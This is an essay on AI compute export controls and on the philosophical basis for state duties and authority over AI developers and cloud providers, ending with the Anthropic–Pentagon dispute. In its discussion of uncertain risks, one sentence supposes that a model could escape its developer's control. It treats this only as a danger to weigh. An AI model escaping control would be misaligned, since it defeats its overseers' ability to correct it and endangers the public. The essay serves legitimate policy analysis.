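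The United States had already imposed explicit customer checks on some buyers in China. In January 2026 it made sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies possible again. One condition in the Federal Register rule is that the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must describe those procedures to BIS and list any intended cloud users from eight places, including Russia, Iran and China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. So a Chinese data center that buys H200s has a clearer written duty to screen its cloud customers than an American one that rents out the same chips in the United States.

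### Existing services and future chips

Many data centers were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue above the threshold. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat works because data centers constantly replace and expand their hardware, and a data center that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

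Whether past deals needed a license is open to dispute. BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014 supported operators who rented to Chinese companies. As recently as May 31, 2026, BIS assured bona fide data center operators that its new guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Morrison Foerster describes some of the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments as "contestable". An operator might therefore apply for a license to protect its supply of chips while denying that it had ever needed one.

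The rule also now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The exemption doesn't cover § 744.24, so an American cloud company that brings chips into Malaysia without the country license still needs a license if it plans to rent more than 760 H100s to a Chinese customer.

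### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

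The Diffusion Rule, also using TPP, would have let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year under a license exception, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. That is about 1,700 H100s. This threshold would have limited what a buyer could import, whereas the November rule limits what a data center can supply to particular customers. Under the November rule, a data center in a country with no special restrictions can buy more chips than the unenforced limit would have allowed, provided it is careful about who rents them.

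The repeal also removes export controls on model weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy a model. BIS kept a provision that lets the United States regulate advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The whole scheme depends on that provision because most of the chips are made in Taiwan.

### The case for the rule, and the objections

The government's main argument for the rule is consistency. US law already forbids unlicensed sales of these chips to Chinese companies, and a company that rents a chip in Malaysia can use it much as if it owned the chip in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule lists the dangers as better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms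 and disinformation.

This is persuasive if the sales restrictions are meant to limit how much computing Chinese companies have. Egan and Heim reply that renting chips to Chinese companies gives the United States information and leverage that it loses when those companies turn to other suppliers. The licensing system could preserve some of that advantage, since BIS can approve a customer and attach conditions. Much depends on how many licenses BIS grants, and it has not had time to establish a record.

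The rule quickly disrupted the AI cloud business. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of business delayed or canceled since the rule, and reports that Nvidia told partners to stop server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Banks have also paused related loans. Some of this business may return once companies have licenses, so the total shouldn't be read as permanent losses. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training back to China and use foreign data centers to run the finished models.

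The firm's analysts support some export controls, but in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue that badly designed ones damage American interests and that politicians aren't thinking through the consequences. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. If that is roughly right, Chinese developers have a large supply of chips that checks on cloud customers won't affect.

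Companies also complain about how the government made the rule. It was an "interim final" rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written itself. This matters to the companies because BIS will have to interpret phrases such as "linked data centers". A week earlier, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) had described BIS as stepping up enforcement while engaging less with industry.

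Chinese critics object to what foreign data centers have to reveal to the US government. Before the November rule, an analysis from Fudan University argued that US licensing was becoming "a largely one-way transparency requirement". Applicants would have to disclose their business model, the companies renting from them and the design of the AI models. A Malaysian operator's tenants might reasonably worry about this even if they have no connection with China.

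Others see the policy as inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found mixed signals in January, when the administration was allowing H200 sales to China while Congress was trying to restrict cloud access. The November rule makes the contrast sharper. A Chinese company may be able to buy H200s with a license and install them in China, where the United States cannot switch them off, but a provider needs a license to rent it H100s in Malaysia. The reason may be bargaining or a wish to protect Nvidia's sales, but neither fits easily with the consistency argument.

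### What Congress is considering

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells to an operator in Virginia never leaves the country, so a Chinese company that rents it over the internet does not appear to trigger § 744.24. Closing that gap would probably require controlling remote access to chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly give BIS that authority. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 13, 2026, and a Senate version was still waiting for a vote in the summer, according to the technology site Gear Live. The act would not impose checks directly, so cloud companies would not know their duties until BIS wrote rules under it. Its supporters want to remove doubts about whether existing export law covers remote access, a question that could end up in court.

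This winter's defense bill has overtaken it for now. The text that negotiators released on December 8 contains three other measures on chip exports to China: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help a seller discover that its chips had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was using them in Malaysia.

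### The European Union and China

The EU mainly regulates cloud companies' own conduct. Under its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, cloud and data center companies must protect their systems and give the authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These duties don't depend on who the customers are. The EU does require identity checks in online shopping. Under the Digital Services Act, online marketplaces, including app stores, must collect a trader's name, contact details, proof of identity and payment account before letting it sell to consumers, and must suspend traders who don't correct false information. These checks are meant to help customers find the seller when something goes wrong, and are unrelated to how much computing a company uses.

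China gives app stores a more direct role in enforcing AI rules. Since January 2023, its regulations on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, have required app stores to check whether an app has completed the necessary security assessment and government registration. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask whether an app generates content with AI and check how it labels that content.

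An app store in China can check much of a developer's compliance by looking for a registration, because the government has already decided what the developer must submit and to whom. Compute providers in the United States have no comparable document to ask for. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but no law requires a cloud company to check for one before providing compute.

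## Where does a state's duty to secure others' compliance come from?

A government that makes developers test their models, or makes data centers check their customers, needs a reason to concern itself with other people's conduct. Philosophers have offered several, mostly in work on poverty and climate change.

### Four starting points

In *Basic Rights* (1980), Henry Shue argued that a right to physical security requires society to guarantee people's security against standard threats, as well as requiring each person to refrain from assault. Without that protection, the right gives people little security where such threats are common. He concluded that every basic right involves three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them against others who would deprive them, and to aid them if they lose it anyway. The duty to protect includes both enforcing the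 duty to avoid depriving and designing institutions that don't give people strong incentives to breach it.

International human rights bodies now speak of duties to "respect, protect, and fulfil", a phrase that Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, describes as almost a mantra. For AI, Shue's point about incentives may be the most useful. A developer that spends three months testing a model can lose customers to one that spends three weeks. A rule that holds both to the same standard removes the temptation to shorten testing, which can arise even if neither company means any harm.

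*Wrong about Rights*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Shue builds his conclusion into his definition, turning a person's right not to be murdered by her neighbor into the neighbor's duty to stop third parties from murdering her. The objection is fair when the duty falls on neighbors. It is weaker when the duty falls on the state, since most libertarians who accept a state want it to provide police.

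Onora O'Neill's account of justice focuses on those who bear obligations. *Global justice* (2004) argues that nobody takes a right seriously unless it comes with obligations that their bearers can carry out. O'Neill's *Agents of Justice* (2001) examines the usual assumption that states are the primary agents of justice and everyone else is a secondary agent, who contributes mainly by conforming to the state's just requirements. Williams explains in *Ranking Agents of Justice* (2018) that a primary agent can determine how principles of justice become institutions in some domain. California's legislature acted as a primary agent when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a developer that publishes and follows its framework is a secondary agent.

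In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (Caney, 2014), Simon Caney distinguishes between asking how to share the burden of a problem fairly and starting with how to prevent the harm, then working back to who must do what. He takes the second approach, which leads him to second-order responsibilities because the agents best placed to prevent the harm are often those who can change what everyone else does. He bases these responsibilities on that power. *Omitting to Emit* (Eriksson, 2019), a doctoral thesis that applies the argument to supply chains, states the principle formally as follows: if A can make B comply with a duty that B would otherwise ignore, A ought to do so.

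The principle also covers cases in which B can't yet carry out a duty but A could enable B to do so. For example, a small AI company can't easily test whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because it isn't allowed to know them, but a government laboratory could run that test.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that every individual has a natural duty of justice, "natural" because it binds people whether or not they have promised anything. They must comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and help to bring about just arrangements that don't exist yet, at least when they can do so without much burden to themselves. Deriving a duty of the state from this duty of individuals takes a further step. Traditionally, that step is delegation, in which people who can't each supervise an AI company give the job to an institution that can. *Accepting Collective Responsibility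 for the Future* develops a model of this kind for duties to future generations.

### The argument in five lines

The reasoning these philosophers share runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a claim that others not expose them to undue risk.
2. Some actors will not honor that claim unprompted.
3. The state can get them to honor it at an acceptable cost.
4. An agent that can get others to honor such a claim at an acceptable cost ought to do so.
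5. So the state ought to get them to honor it.

The argument needs premise 4 to connect the ability to an obligation, because the other premises describe only a claim, a failure and an ability. Premise 4 is easy to leave out because the others sound sufficient without it.

Shue supplies premise 1, since he thinks the claim comes first and the duties follow from it. Caney could base premise 2 on the record on climate change, where emissions kept rising through 25 years of negotiations, but the premise still has to be established for AI. O'Neill bears on premise 3 because she insists on asking whether states really have the power everyone attributes to them. Premise 4 is Caney's principle about power, with a limit added on how much the duty can demand. Shue doesn't need premise 4 because he thinks the right already includes a duty to protect. Rawls offers to replace it with the idea that the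 state ought to act because its citizens ought to, and they act through it.

Premise 2 is fairly likely to hold for AI, because it requires only that some company won't take care unprompted, even if the leading ones would. Whether premise 3 holds depends on the measure. Making developers publish a safety plan imposes little burden, though it may achieve little if the fine for ignoring the plan is small.

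As a claim about agents in general, premise 4 is the weakest of the set. Valentini, in *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, points out that Bill Gates could probably supply a small village in the developing world with food, shelter and sanitation, yet few people would call him a human rights violator for not doing so. They would say it of the village's own government. On the view she reconstructs, the difference is that a state enjoys a socially accepted right to rule the villagers and to keep outsiders from interfering, and those privileges are legitimate only if it looks after the people it rules. This repairs premise 4 for states, by deriving the duty from the state's authority. (Whether a duty to protect can in turn give the state authority over private firms is a separate question.)

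With that repair, the argument's weak point for AI is premise 1. The dispute is about whether a frontier model imposes undue risk, since hardly anyone denies that people have a claim against such risk.

### When nobody knows the odds

Insurers can price the risk from drunk drivers because they have records of many past cases. Developers have no such record for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, so it is unclear what they owe people before anything has gone wrong.

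One answer is that imposing a risk is itself a wrong. If a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he has wronged her even if the gun only clicks and she never finds out. She didn't agree to the risk and gains nothing from it. People exposed to a dangerous model are in a similar position, except that they may share in its benefits. Eriksson's version of the duty not to harm fits this view, since it rules out actions that one can expect to do harm, even if the harm isn't certain.

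Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Eriksson can estimate it for climate change: emitting a kilogram of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, does about as much expected harm as making someone suffer seriously for 25 minutes. For AI the multiplication is just as easy, but the inputs are missing. Suppose that the model trained on 20,000 rented chips might help a terrorist kill a million people. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, then

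1,000,000 deaths × 1/10,000 = 100 expected deaths,

and no responsible company would release it. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the figure is 0.01, a level that many ordinary industries accept. Both probabilities are invented, but informed people could disagree by that much, and tests before release might not bring them much closer together.

Opponents argue that a risk this speculative can't justify an enforceable duty. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, so if that were enough, a regulator could forbid anything. Opponents add that enforcement would certainly burden companies that have so far harmed nobody.

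Delay can also cause deaths. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, which led to many preventable deaths. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technologies, though they don't oppose controls on risk. If they are right, a rule that delays a model sets some people's claim to safety against other people's claim to, say, a drug that the model would have helped to find. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* makes a similar argument against Caney, that fundamental interests can conflict, so a theory that bases a right against harm on them needs a way to weigh them.

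Climate ethicists have worked on this problem for longer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two rules for acting without reliable probabilities. One, which Stephen Gardiner adapts from Rawls, is that people should put avoiding the worst outcome first if they can't assign probabilities, don't care much about gains above the minimum they could guarantee themselves, and care a great deal about not falling below it. AI doesn't fit the second condition well, because about one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, by the figures Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, and people that poor have good reason to care about gains.

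Shue's own rule suits AI better. It applies when the possible losses are massive, the mechanism that would cause them is well understood and the conditions for it are building up, and prevention doesn't cost too much. People should then keep making the losses less likely, whatever their exact probability, until further effort becomes too expensive.

Under this test, some AI dangers support a duty much better than others. The mechanism of a cyberattack is familiar, and the conditions for more attacks were clearly building up once models like Mythos appeared, though most attacks fall well short of a massive loss. An engineered epidemic could kill millions by a mechanism that biologists understand, but it's harder to say how much a model adds to what a trained biologist can already do. A model that escaped its developer's control might do the most damage, but researchers disagree about how that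 would happen, so this danger least clearly meets Shue's requirement that the mechanism be well understood.

If duties depend on how well people understand a danger, a developer could keep its own duties light by not investigating. The duty to investigate therefore has to come before the others. Skeptics also have their weakest case against this duty, because someone who thinks the evidence is too thin to justify restricting a model has little reason to object to the developer gathering more, unless the testing is too expensive.

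A developer that doesn't know the odds plausibly owes it to people to search honestly for the danger, report what it finds, and strengthen its precautions as the evidence grows. The state can enforce these duties without settling the dispute over probabilities, and SB 53 mostly requires no more than this. To justify blocking a release, the state would have to meet something closer to Shue's full set of conditions. Anyone who thinks imposing the risk is itself wrong will find this too lenient, because evidence of an irreversible catastrophe might not appear until the catastrophe happens. They would require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which is a far more demanding duty than any of the three statutes imposes.

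### Power, role, cost and fair shares

Williams imagines a handful of people outside a burning building with others trapped inside. If one of them were a trained firefighter, most of us would look to him first, because going in is his job. After him we might pick the strongest bystander or the person who started the fire. Williams then supposes that the person who started the fire uses a wheelchair, so the person most to blame is the least able to help. We can therefore arrive at different rescuers depending on whether we go by role, capacity or past involvement. Hickey and colleagues add two more possible grounds for responsibility, benefiting from an injustice and belonging to a particular group.

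Caney also requires more than capacity. As Eriksson reports his argument, an agent has a second-order duty in the climate case only if a massive harm is approaching fast, the agent can do something effective about it, most others can't, and the agent has no conflicting obligations that take priority. States do well on the conditions about ability. They can tax, subsidize, ban and educate, and they can force companies to disclose what they are doing, which Caney counts as a kind of enforcement because it exposes those who don't comply. No company or charity can do all of this. Whether AI poses a massive harm that is approaching fast is part of the same dispute over risk.

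Eriksson concludes that even a state has a duty to secure others' compliance only where it can do so at reasonable cost and without neglecting other duties of the same kind. Eriksson's example is a government that can afford either a climate education program or a road safety program, each of which would get citizens to meet a duty not to harm others. AI rules also compete for money, and for the few engineers who know how to evaluate a frontier model. A state could therefore be obliged to collect incident reports, which is cheap, but not to station inspectors in every data center.

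It may also seem unfair that a state, and so its taxpayers, should pay to make companies do what they ought to be doing anyway. Eriksson answers that special abilities sometimes bring special burdens, at least when enough is at stake. That seems right, but the state doesn't have to carry the whole burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the question of who should act on climate change from the question of who should pay for it, and describes three principles for dividing the bill, based on who caused the problem, who benefited, and who can afford to pay. A developer that creates the risk, profits from the model and can rent 20,000 chips for 150 days has little ground to object if the government checks its compliance and bills it for the work.

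### Do firms have the duty too?

Cloud providers have power as well as states, since they can threaten to switch off a customer's chips, so Caney's principle seems to apply to them too.

O'Neill's discussion of weak states gives the best reason to think that a company may sometimes have to do more than obey the law. She argues that when a state lacks the power to secure justice, it becomes important to recognize what other agents can contribute. Weakness depends on the task, so a country with good hospitals and honest courts is still weak with regard to AI if nobody in its government can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. According to Williams, Caney prefers to think of primary and secondary agents as roles that anyone may play, depending on the circumstances. This view suits a cloud company, which might only need to follow the law in one country but have to use its own judgment in another.

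A weak state can't have a duty to do now what it is unable to do, but in Valentini's account, it has a long-term responsibility to develop the ability. For most governments, that would mean hiring people who can evaluate models.

It is harder to say how far a company's duty goes. Williams objects that basing responsibility on capacity alone ignores the burden that acting would place on the company. Almost everyone also has some capacity to help, so responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels it. He thinks a company's part in causing an injustice is a stronger ground, and a provider does contribute to a dangerous training run by supplying the machines. But Eriksson doubts that involvement in someone else's wrongdoing adds anything to the ordinary duty not to do harm. If a provider has good reason to expect that a customer is building a weapon, it must refuse service for the same reason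 that a shopkeeper must refuse to sell ammunition to a man who has just said he plans to kill someone. If it has no reason to expect harm, it has done nothing wrong. This first-order duty covers flagrant cases, but it doesn't yet require the provider to investigate its customers.

Another argument is that some companies have become enough like governments to take on a government's duties. Karp assigns specific responsibility for human rights to actors that are "relevantly public", and holds that a company can be more public than it appears and a state less so. Valentini argues that companies which in practice enjoy some of a sovereign's privileges also acquire some of its responsibilities. A large cloud company writes rules for its customers, judges whether they have broken them and cuts them off if they have. It isn't easy for customers to go elsewhere, because three firms serve most developers.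 But on Valentini's account, a company owes these responsibilities to its immediate subjects, who for a cloud company are its customers. Her argument therefore gives the company a reason to treat customers fairly before suspending their accounts, but much less reason to investigate them on behalf of strangers.

The remaining basis for the duty is that the provider is able to check, and this is a strong basis only when nobody better placed is checking. Suppose the 20,000 chips are in a country with no AI agency, and the provider's staff notice that a customer has lied about the purpose of the run. The provider ought to ask questions, and to stop the run if the answers are alarming, even though no law requires it to. In a country with a competent agency, reporting what its staff saw would usually be enough.

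## Does that duty give the state authority over private firms?

A duty to make other people comply doesn't automatically include a right to give them orders. Suppose a residents' association promises local parents that it will get drivers to slow down outside a school. The drivers already have a duty to drive safely, and the promise gives the association a duty to try to make them do so. But if one of its volunteers announces a limit of 15 miles an hour, drivers have no new obligation to obey it, and she can't fine those who exceed it. The association can only try to persuade them, for example by putting up posters.

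A city that sets the same limit claims more than this. It claims a permission to coerce, meaning that it may make and enforce rules whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them. It also claims a power to bind, meaning that setting the limit gives drivers a new duty to keep to 15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) treats these as separate ideas and reserves the term "right to rule" for a state that has both, along with a claim to its subjects' obedience.

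AI rules depend on the state's power to create binding duties because much of their content is arbitrary. A training run of 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than a slightly smaller one. A developer may owe it to the public to plan for disasters at either size, but it has a duty to publish a plan at exactly 10^26 operations only if a legislature can create that duty.

So the argument that the state ought to secure compliance needs a further premise connecting that duty to a right to command or coerce. Valentini's explanation of why the duty falls on states can't provide this connection, because she derives the duty from the state's accepted right to rule. Using the duty to prove that right would be circular.

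### Would firms do better by obeying?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought authority exists to serve the people under it. On his "service conception", someone normally has authority over a person if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying his orders than by relying on her own judgment. His orders then replace her judgment on the matter, rather than being one more thing for her to weigh. *The Problem of Authority* modifies this account and defends it against critics. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. A woman may have good reason to choose her own husband even if a matchmaker would choose better, but hardly any of a company's safety decisions are ones where deciding for itself matters that much.

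Developers already have reasons not to expose people to undue risk, so the state's authority over them depends on whether they would respect those reasons better by obeying a regulator. This is doubtful when the developer knows far more than the regulator. For the same reason, Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs.

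But knowing more doesn't always lead to acting better. Suppose that ten of a developer's next hundred models are dangerous. Its own testers would identify nine of them, while a government agency would identify only seven. The developer's managers, under pressure to launch, release three of the nine anyway. The developer therefore stops six dangerous models, and would have stopped seven by obeying the agency. If the managers overruled their testers only once, the developer would stop eight, and obedience would make things worse. (The figures are invented, and assume that both sets of testers raise equally many false alarms.)

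On Raz's account, the most careful developers are the least bound by the agency's decisions. This is awkward because every developer is likely to think it is one of the careful ones. The agency would do better to require the developer to hand over its testers' results and then decide on the basis of those, since it could then stop all nine. Raz's theory therefore supports a duty to disclose test results even where the regulator is a poor judge of models, provided the developer reports honestly.

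Engineers may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but that doesn't make them experts on how much risk strangers should have to bear. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, an elected legislature's decision about acceptable risk could bind a company that understands the technology better than the legislators do, because the people exposed to the risk had some say in the decision.

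Darwall (2011) raises a deeper objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The safety chief at one AI company might make better decisions about a rival's models than the rival's own managers would. The rival might be wise to follow her advice, but she has no right to its obedience. Raz can reply that a political authority also needs effective power, which she lacks. That explains why she can't govern the rival, but it's less clear why adding power to good advice should create a right to obedience.

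### From governing and rescuing to commanding

Another answer starts with the state's duty to govern. Leslie Green's article "The Duty to Govern" (2007) discusses an idea associated with the legal philosopher John Finnis, that communities have problems only common rules can solve, so those with the effective power to solve them have a responsibility to do so. If a state must govern, it seems it must also be allowed to do what governing requires.

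This argument suits AI rules that mainly coordinate developers. Someone has to decide which incidents developers must report, to whom and how fast, and one rule that everybody follows is more useful than several better rules that different developers follow. The argument also favors whichever government can do this coordinating. Congress has no statute for frontier developers, so for now it favors California and New York.

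A duty to do something is normally a duty to do it by means one is entitled to use, as the residents' association found. Even if the state were permitted to issue rules, it wouldn't follow that anyone must obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Green himself, along with the philosopher A. John Simmons, as holding that people have a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that only their own consent can waive it.

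Christopher Wellman tries to justify coercion without consent. His argument rests on the samaritan duty to rescue someone in serious danger when the cost is reasonable. If a man is dying and the only way to get him to a hospital is to take a stranger's car, a bystander may take it without asking. Wellman thinks that states may coerce people for the same reason, because life without a state would put everyone in danger and no voluntary arrangement would prevent it. He and Simmons debate the argument in Wellman and Simmons' *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*

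The car example shows that coercion can be permissible, but the bystander gains no right to tell the owner where to drive next week. To establish a duty to obey, Wellman adds that each citizen must do a fair share of the work of rescue, and that the law may set those shares. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, replies that the principle can't justify requiring people to support a state's central functions. One difficulty is that an easy rescue places little burden on the rescuer, whereas taxes and military service can be very burdensome. Valentini goes further than Wellman in one respect, arguing in her work on disaster relief that duties to help the needy are always enforceable within a political community.

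A developer has less to complain about than the owner of the car, who did nothing to cause the emergency. When a state stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, it prevents the company from creating a danger. But both arguments require that the danger be real and that no milder measure would work. A duty to publish a safety plan imposes so little burden that it passes easily. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 imposed a much greater burden, and the government never published the evidence that would show whether it was necessary.

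### Restraint among competitors

Immanuel Kant's argument in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) fits competing developers more closely. Kant held that no one has to leave other people's possessions alone unless they give him equal assurance that they will leave his alone. No private person can provide that assurance, because one side's promise doesn't bind the other, and nobody has a right to impose his own will on everyone else as law. Only a public authority that binds everyone can provide it. People who can't avoid living side by side therefore have a duty to accept such an authority, and may force one another to do so.

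Developers that cut testing short have an excuse, because a quicker rival might take their customers. If two of them promised each other to test for longer, either could break the promise, and it wouldn't cover a third company. A law that requires, say, three months of testing from everyone removes the excuse. If this argument works, it gives the state both permission to coerce developers and the power to bind them, because their duty to test for that long depends on there being a common rule.

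The argument from assurance doesn't apply to every duty. Kant's argument concerns possessions, and he thought that people have a right to freedom that doesn't depend on any institution. A trucking company can't excuse using drunk drivers by pointing out that its competitors do too. Similarly, a developer that knows its model will give a novice a workable recipe for a pathogen must withhold the model, whatever its rivals do. Assurance matters for precautions beyond these basic duties, when a firm's main reason to skip them is that its competitors will. A state can also provide assurance only as far as its power extends, which leaves a large question about developers in other countries.

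### The case against authority

Simmons thinks all of these arguments fail. He defends philosophical anarchism, arguing that authority requires consent and that hardly anyone has consented to be governed, so existing states have no general right to obedience. Staying in a country doesn't count as consent, since leaving is too hard for most people. David Hume compared treating residence as consent to telling a man who had been carried onto a ship in his sleep that he was free to jump into the sea.

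Simmons's argument is of limited use to companies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, he counts silence or conduct as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to give it, and refusing is neither difficult nor ruinous. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice meets these conditions far better than a person born in France, because it has lawyers, chose to sell in Europe, and could have declined. A small developer with one product and nowhere else to sell it has consented less freely. Simmons also thinks that even where no state has authority, people have a moral duty not to endanger others, and others may stop them from doing so. On his view, developers could reject only the arbitrary part of the law, such as a 15-day deadline they never agreed to.

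Michael Huemer, in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), asks why a government may do things that would be wrong for anyone else. He accepts that an emergency can justify force. If a lifeboat is sinking, one passenger may force the others to bail out water, but this doesn't entitle him to give orders unrelated to keeping the boat afloat. He may also use force only if the boat really is in danger.

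Huemer's lifeboat example is a good guide for designing emergency powers over AI, but it understates the need for rules that are partly arbitrary. If the passengers must bail for hours, somebody has to set the shifts. A passenger who ignores them because he would have chosen different ones leaves more water in the boat. Huemer could answer that the passenger who complies does so because the schedule is useful, and that this isn't obedience, but the difference is mostly philosophical for a company deciding whether to report an incident on time.

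Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the most direct challenge to second-order duties. Nozick saw rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize rights violations and would therefore permit violating one person's rights to prevent several other violations. A state that tries to maximize compliance risks reasoning this way, for instance by searching the files of a hundred innocent companies to catch one guilty one.

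The objection is weaker against rules on a developer's own risky conduct, because a company has no right to impose undue risk. Nozick let the state forbid some activities that only might hurt people, but he thought it should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic who can't drive to work. It would owe nothing to a man it stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers. Whether a government should compensate a developer for a blocked release would depend on which of these two cases the release resembles. There is a reasonable case for sharing the cost of delay when nobody can yet estimate a model's dangers, though a large developer can absorb that cost more easily than the epileptic can. The objection is strongest when the state burdens a firm that isn't creating the risk, such as a cloud company that has to investigate its customers.

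### Do companies have weaker claims than people?

Simmons, Huemer and Nozick mainly defend the natural freedom of persons. A corporation has no natural freedom, because it exists only through a legal act. The law lets it own property, outlive its founders and protect its shareholders from its debts, so it seems fair for the law to attach conditions.

Limited liability makes the case particularly strong for AI. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. Its victims can recover at most $50 billion, and its shareholders lose only what they invested. The remaining $950 billion falls on the victims or the taxpayer. The state can reasonably ask for precautions in return for granting limited liability, because it has helped move the worst losses away from the people who profit from the risk.

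The argument has limits. A condition should relate to the privilege. Limited liability is a good reason to demand safety tests, but not to demand that a company praise the president. The privilege also comes from a particular government, so if a company incorporates in Delaware, California needs a different basis for its demands, such as the company's decision to do business there. Orders to companies also affect people, who don't lose their own claims by working for a corporation. The June order against Anthropic, for example, excluded some of the company's employees because of their nationality.

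Companies therefore have a weak claim to be left alone, but a stronger one to fair treatment. Fair treatment protects employees, customers and the public as well as shareholders. Because companies have this stronger claim, a state with good reason to regulate AI can still lose some of its authority if it regulates them unfairly.

### Secret rules and captured regulators

A company can't follow a rule it hasn't seen, so a completely secret rule has no authority on Raz's account. Developers covered by the White House's testing framework for frontier models may know its terms even though the public doesn't. If they do, they could obey it, and obeying might make them safer. But the framework doesn't give the assurance that Kant thought necessary, because a developer can't tell whether its rivals face the same demands. The public also can't tell whether officials are applying the framework evenly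 or making private bargains.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a classified test of AI models' hacking ability could help hackers, or help developers train their models to pass it. A government can keep the test questions secret and still publish who must take the test, what happens if a model fails, and how to appeal.

Industry capture is harder to detect. A regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises has to learn from them, and they benefit from influencing what it learns. Suppose large developers persuade it to require an audit costing $20 million. They can pay, but a small competitor with safer models may have to close. The rule would protect the large developers' position more than the public. The small company would have little reason to treat the rule as a better guide than its own judgment, though the large developers could hardly object to obeying it, since they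 had asked for it.

### The state as a customer

Governments also buy AI, including for war, and may want fewer restrictions as buyers than they would impose as regulators. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

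The department formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3 and ordered its removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the later court opinion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth had already told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

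Judge Rita Lin of that court blocked both measures in August. She also struck down one of the two legal designations behind the blacklisting, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

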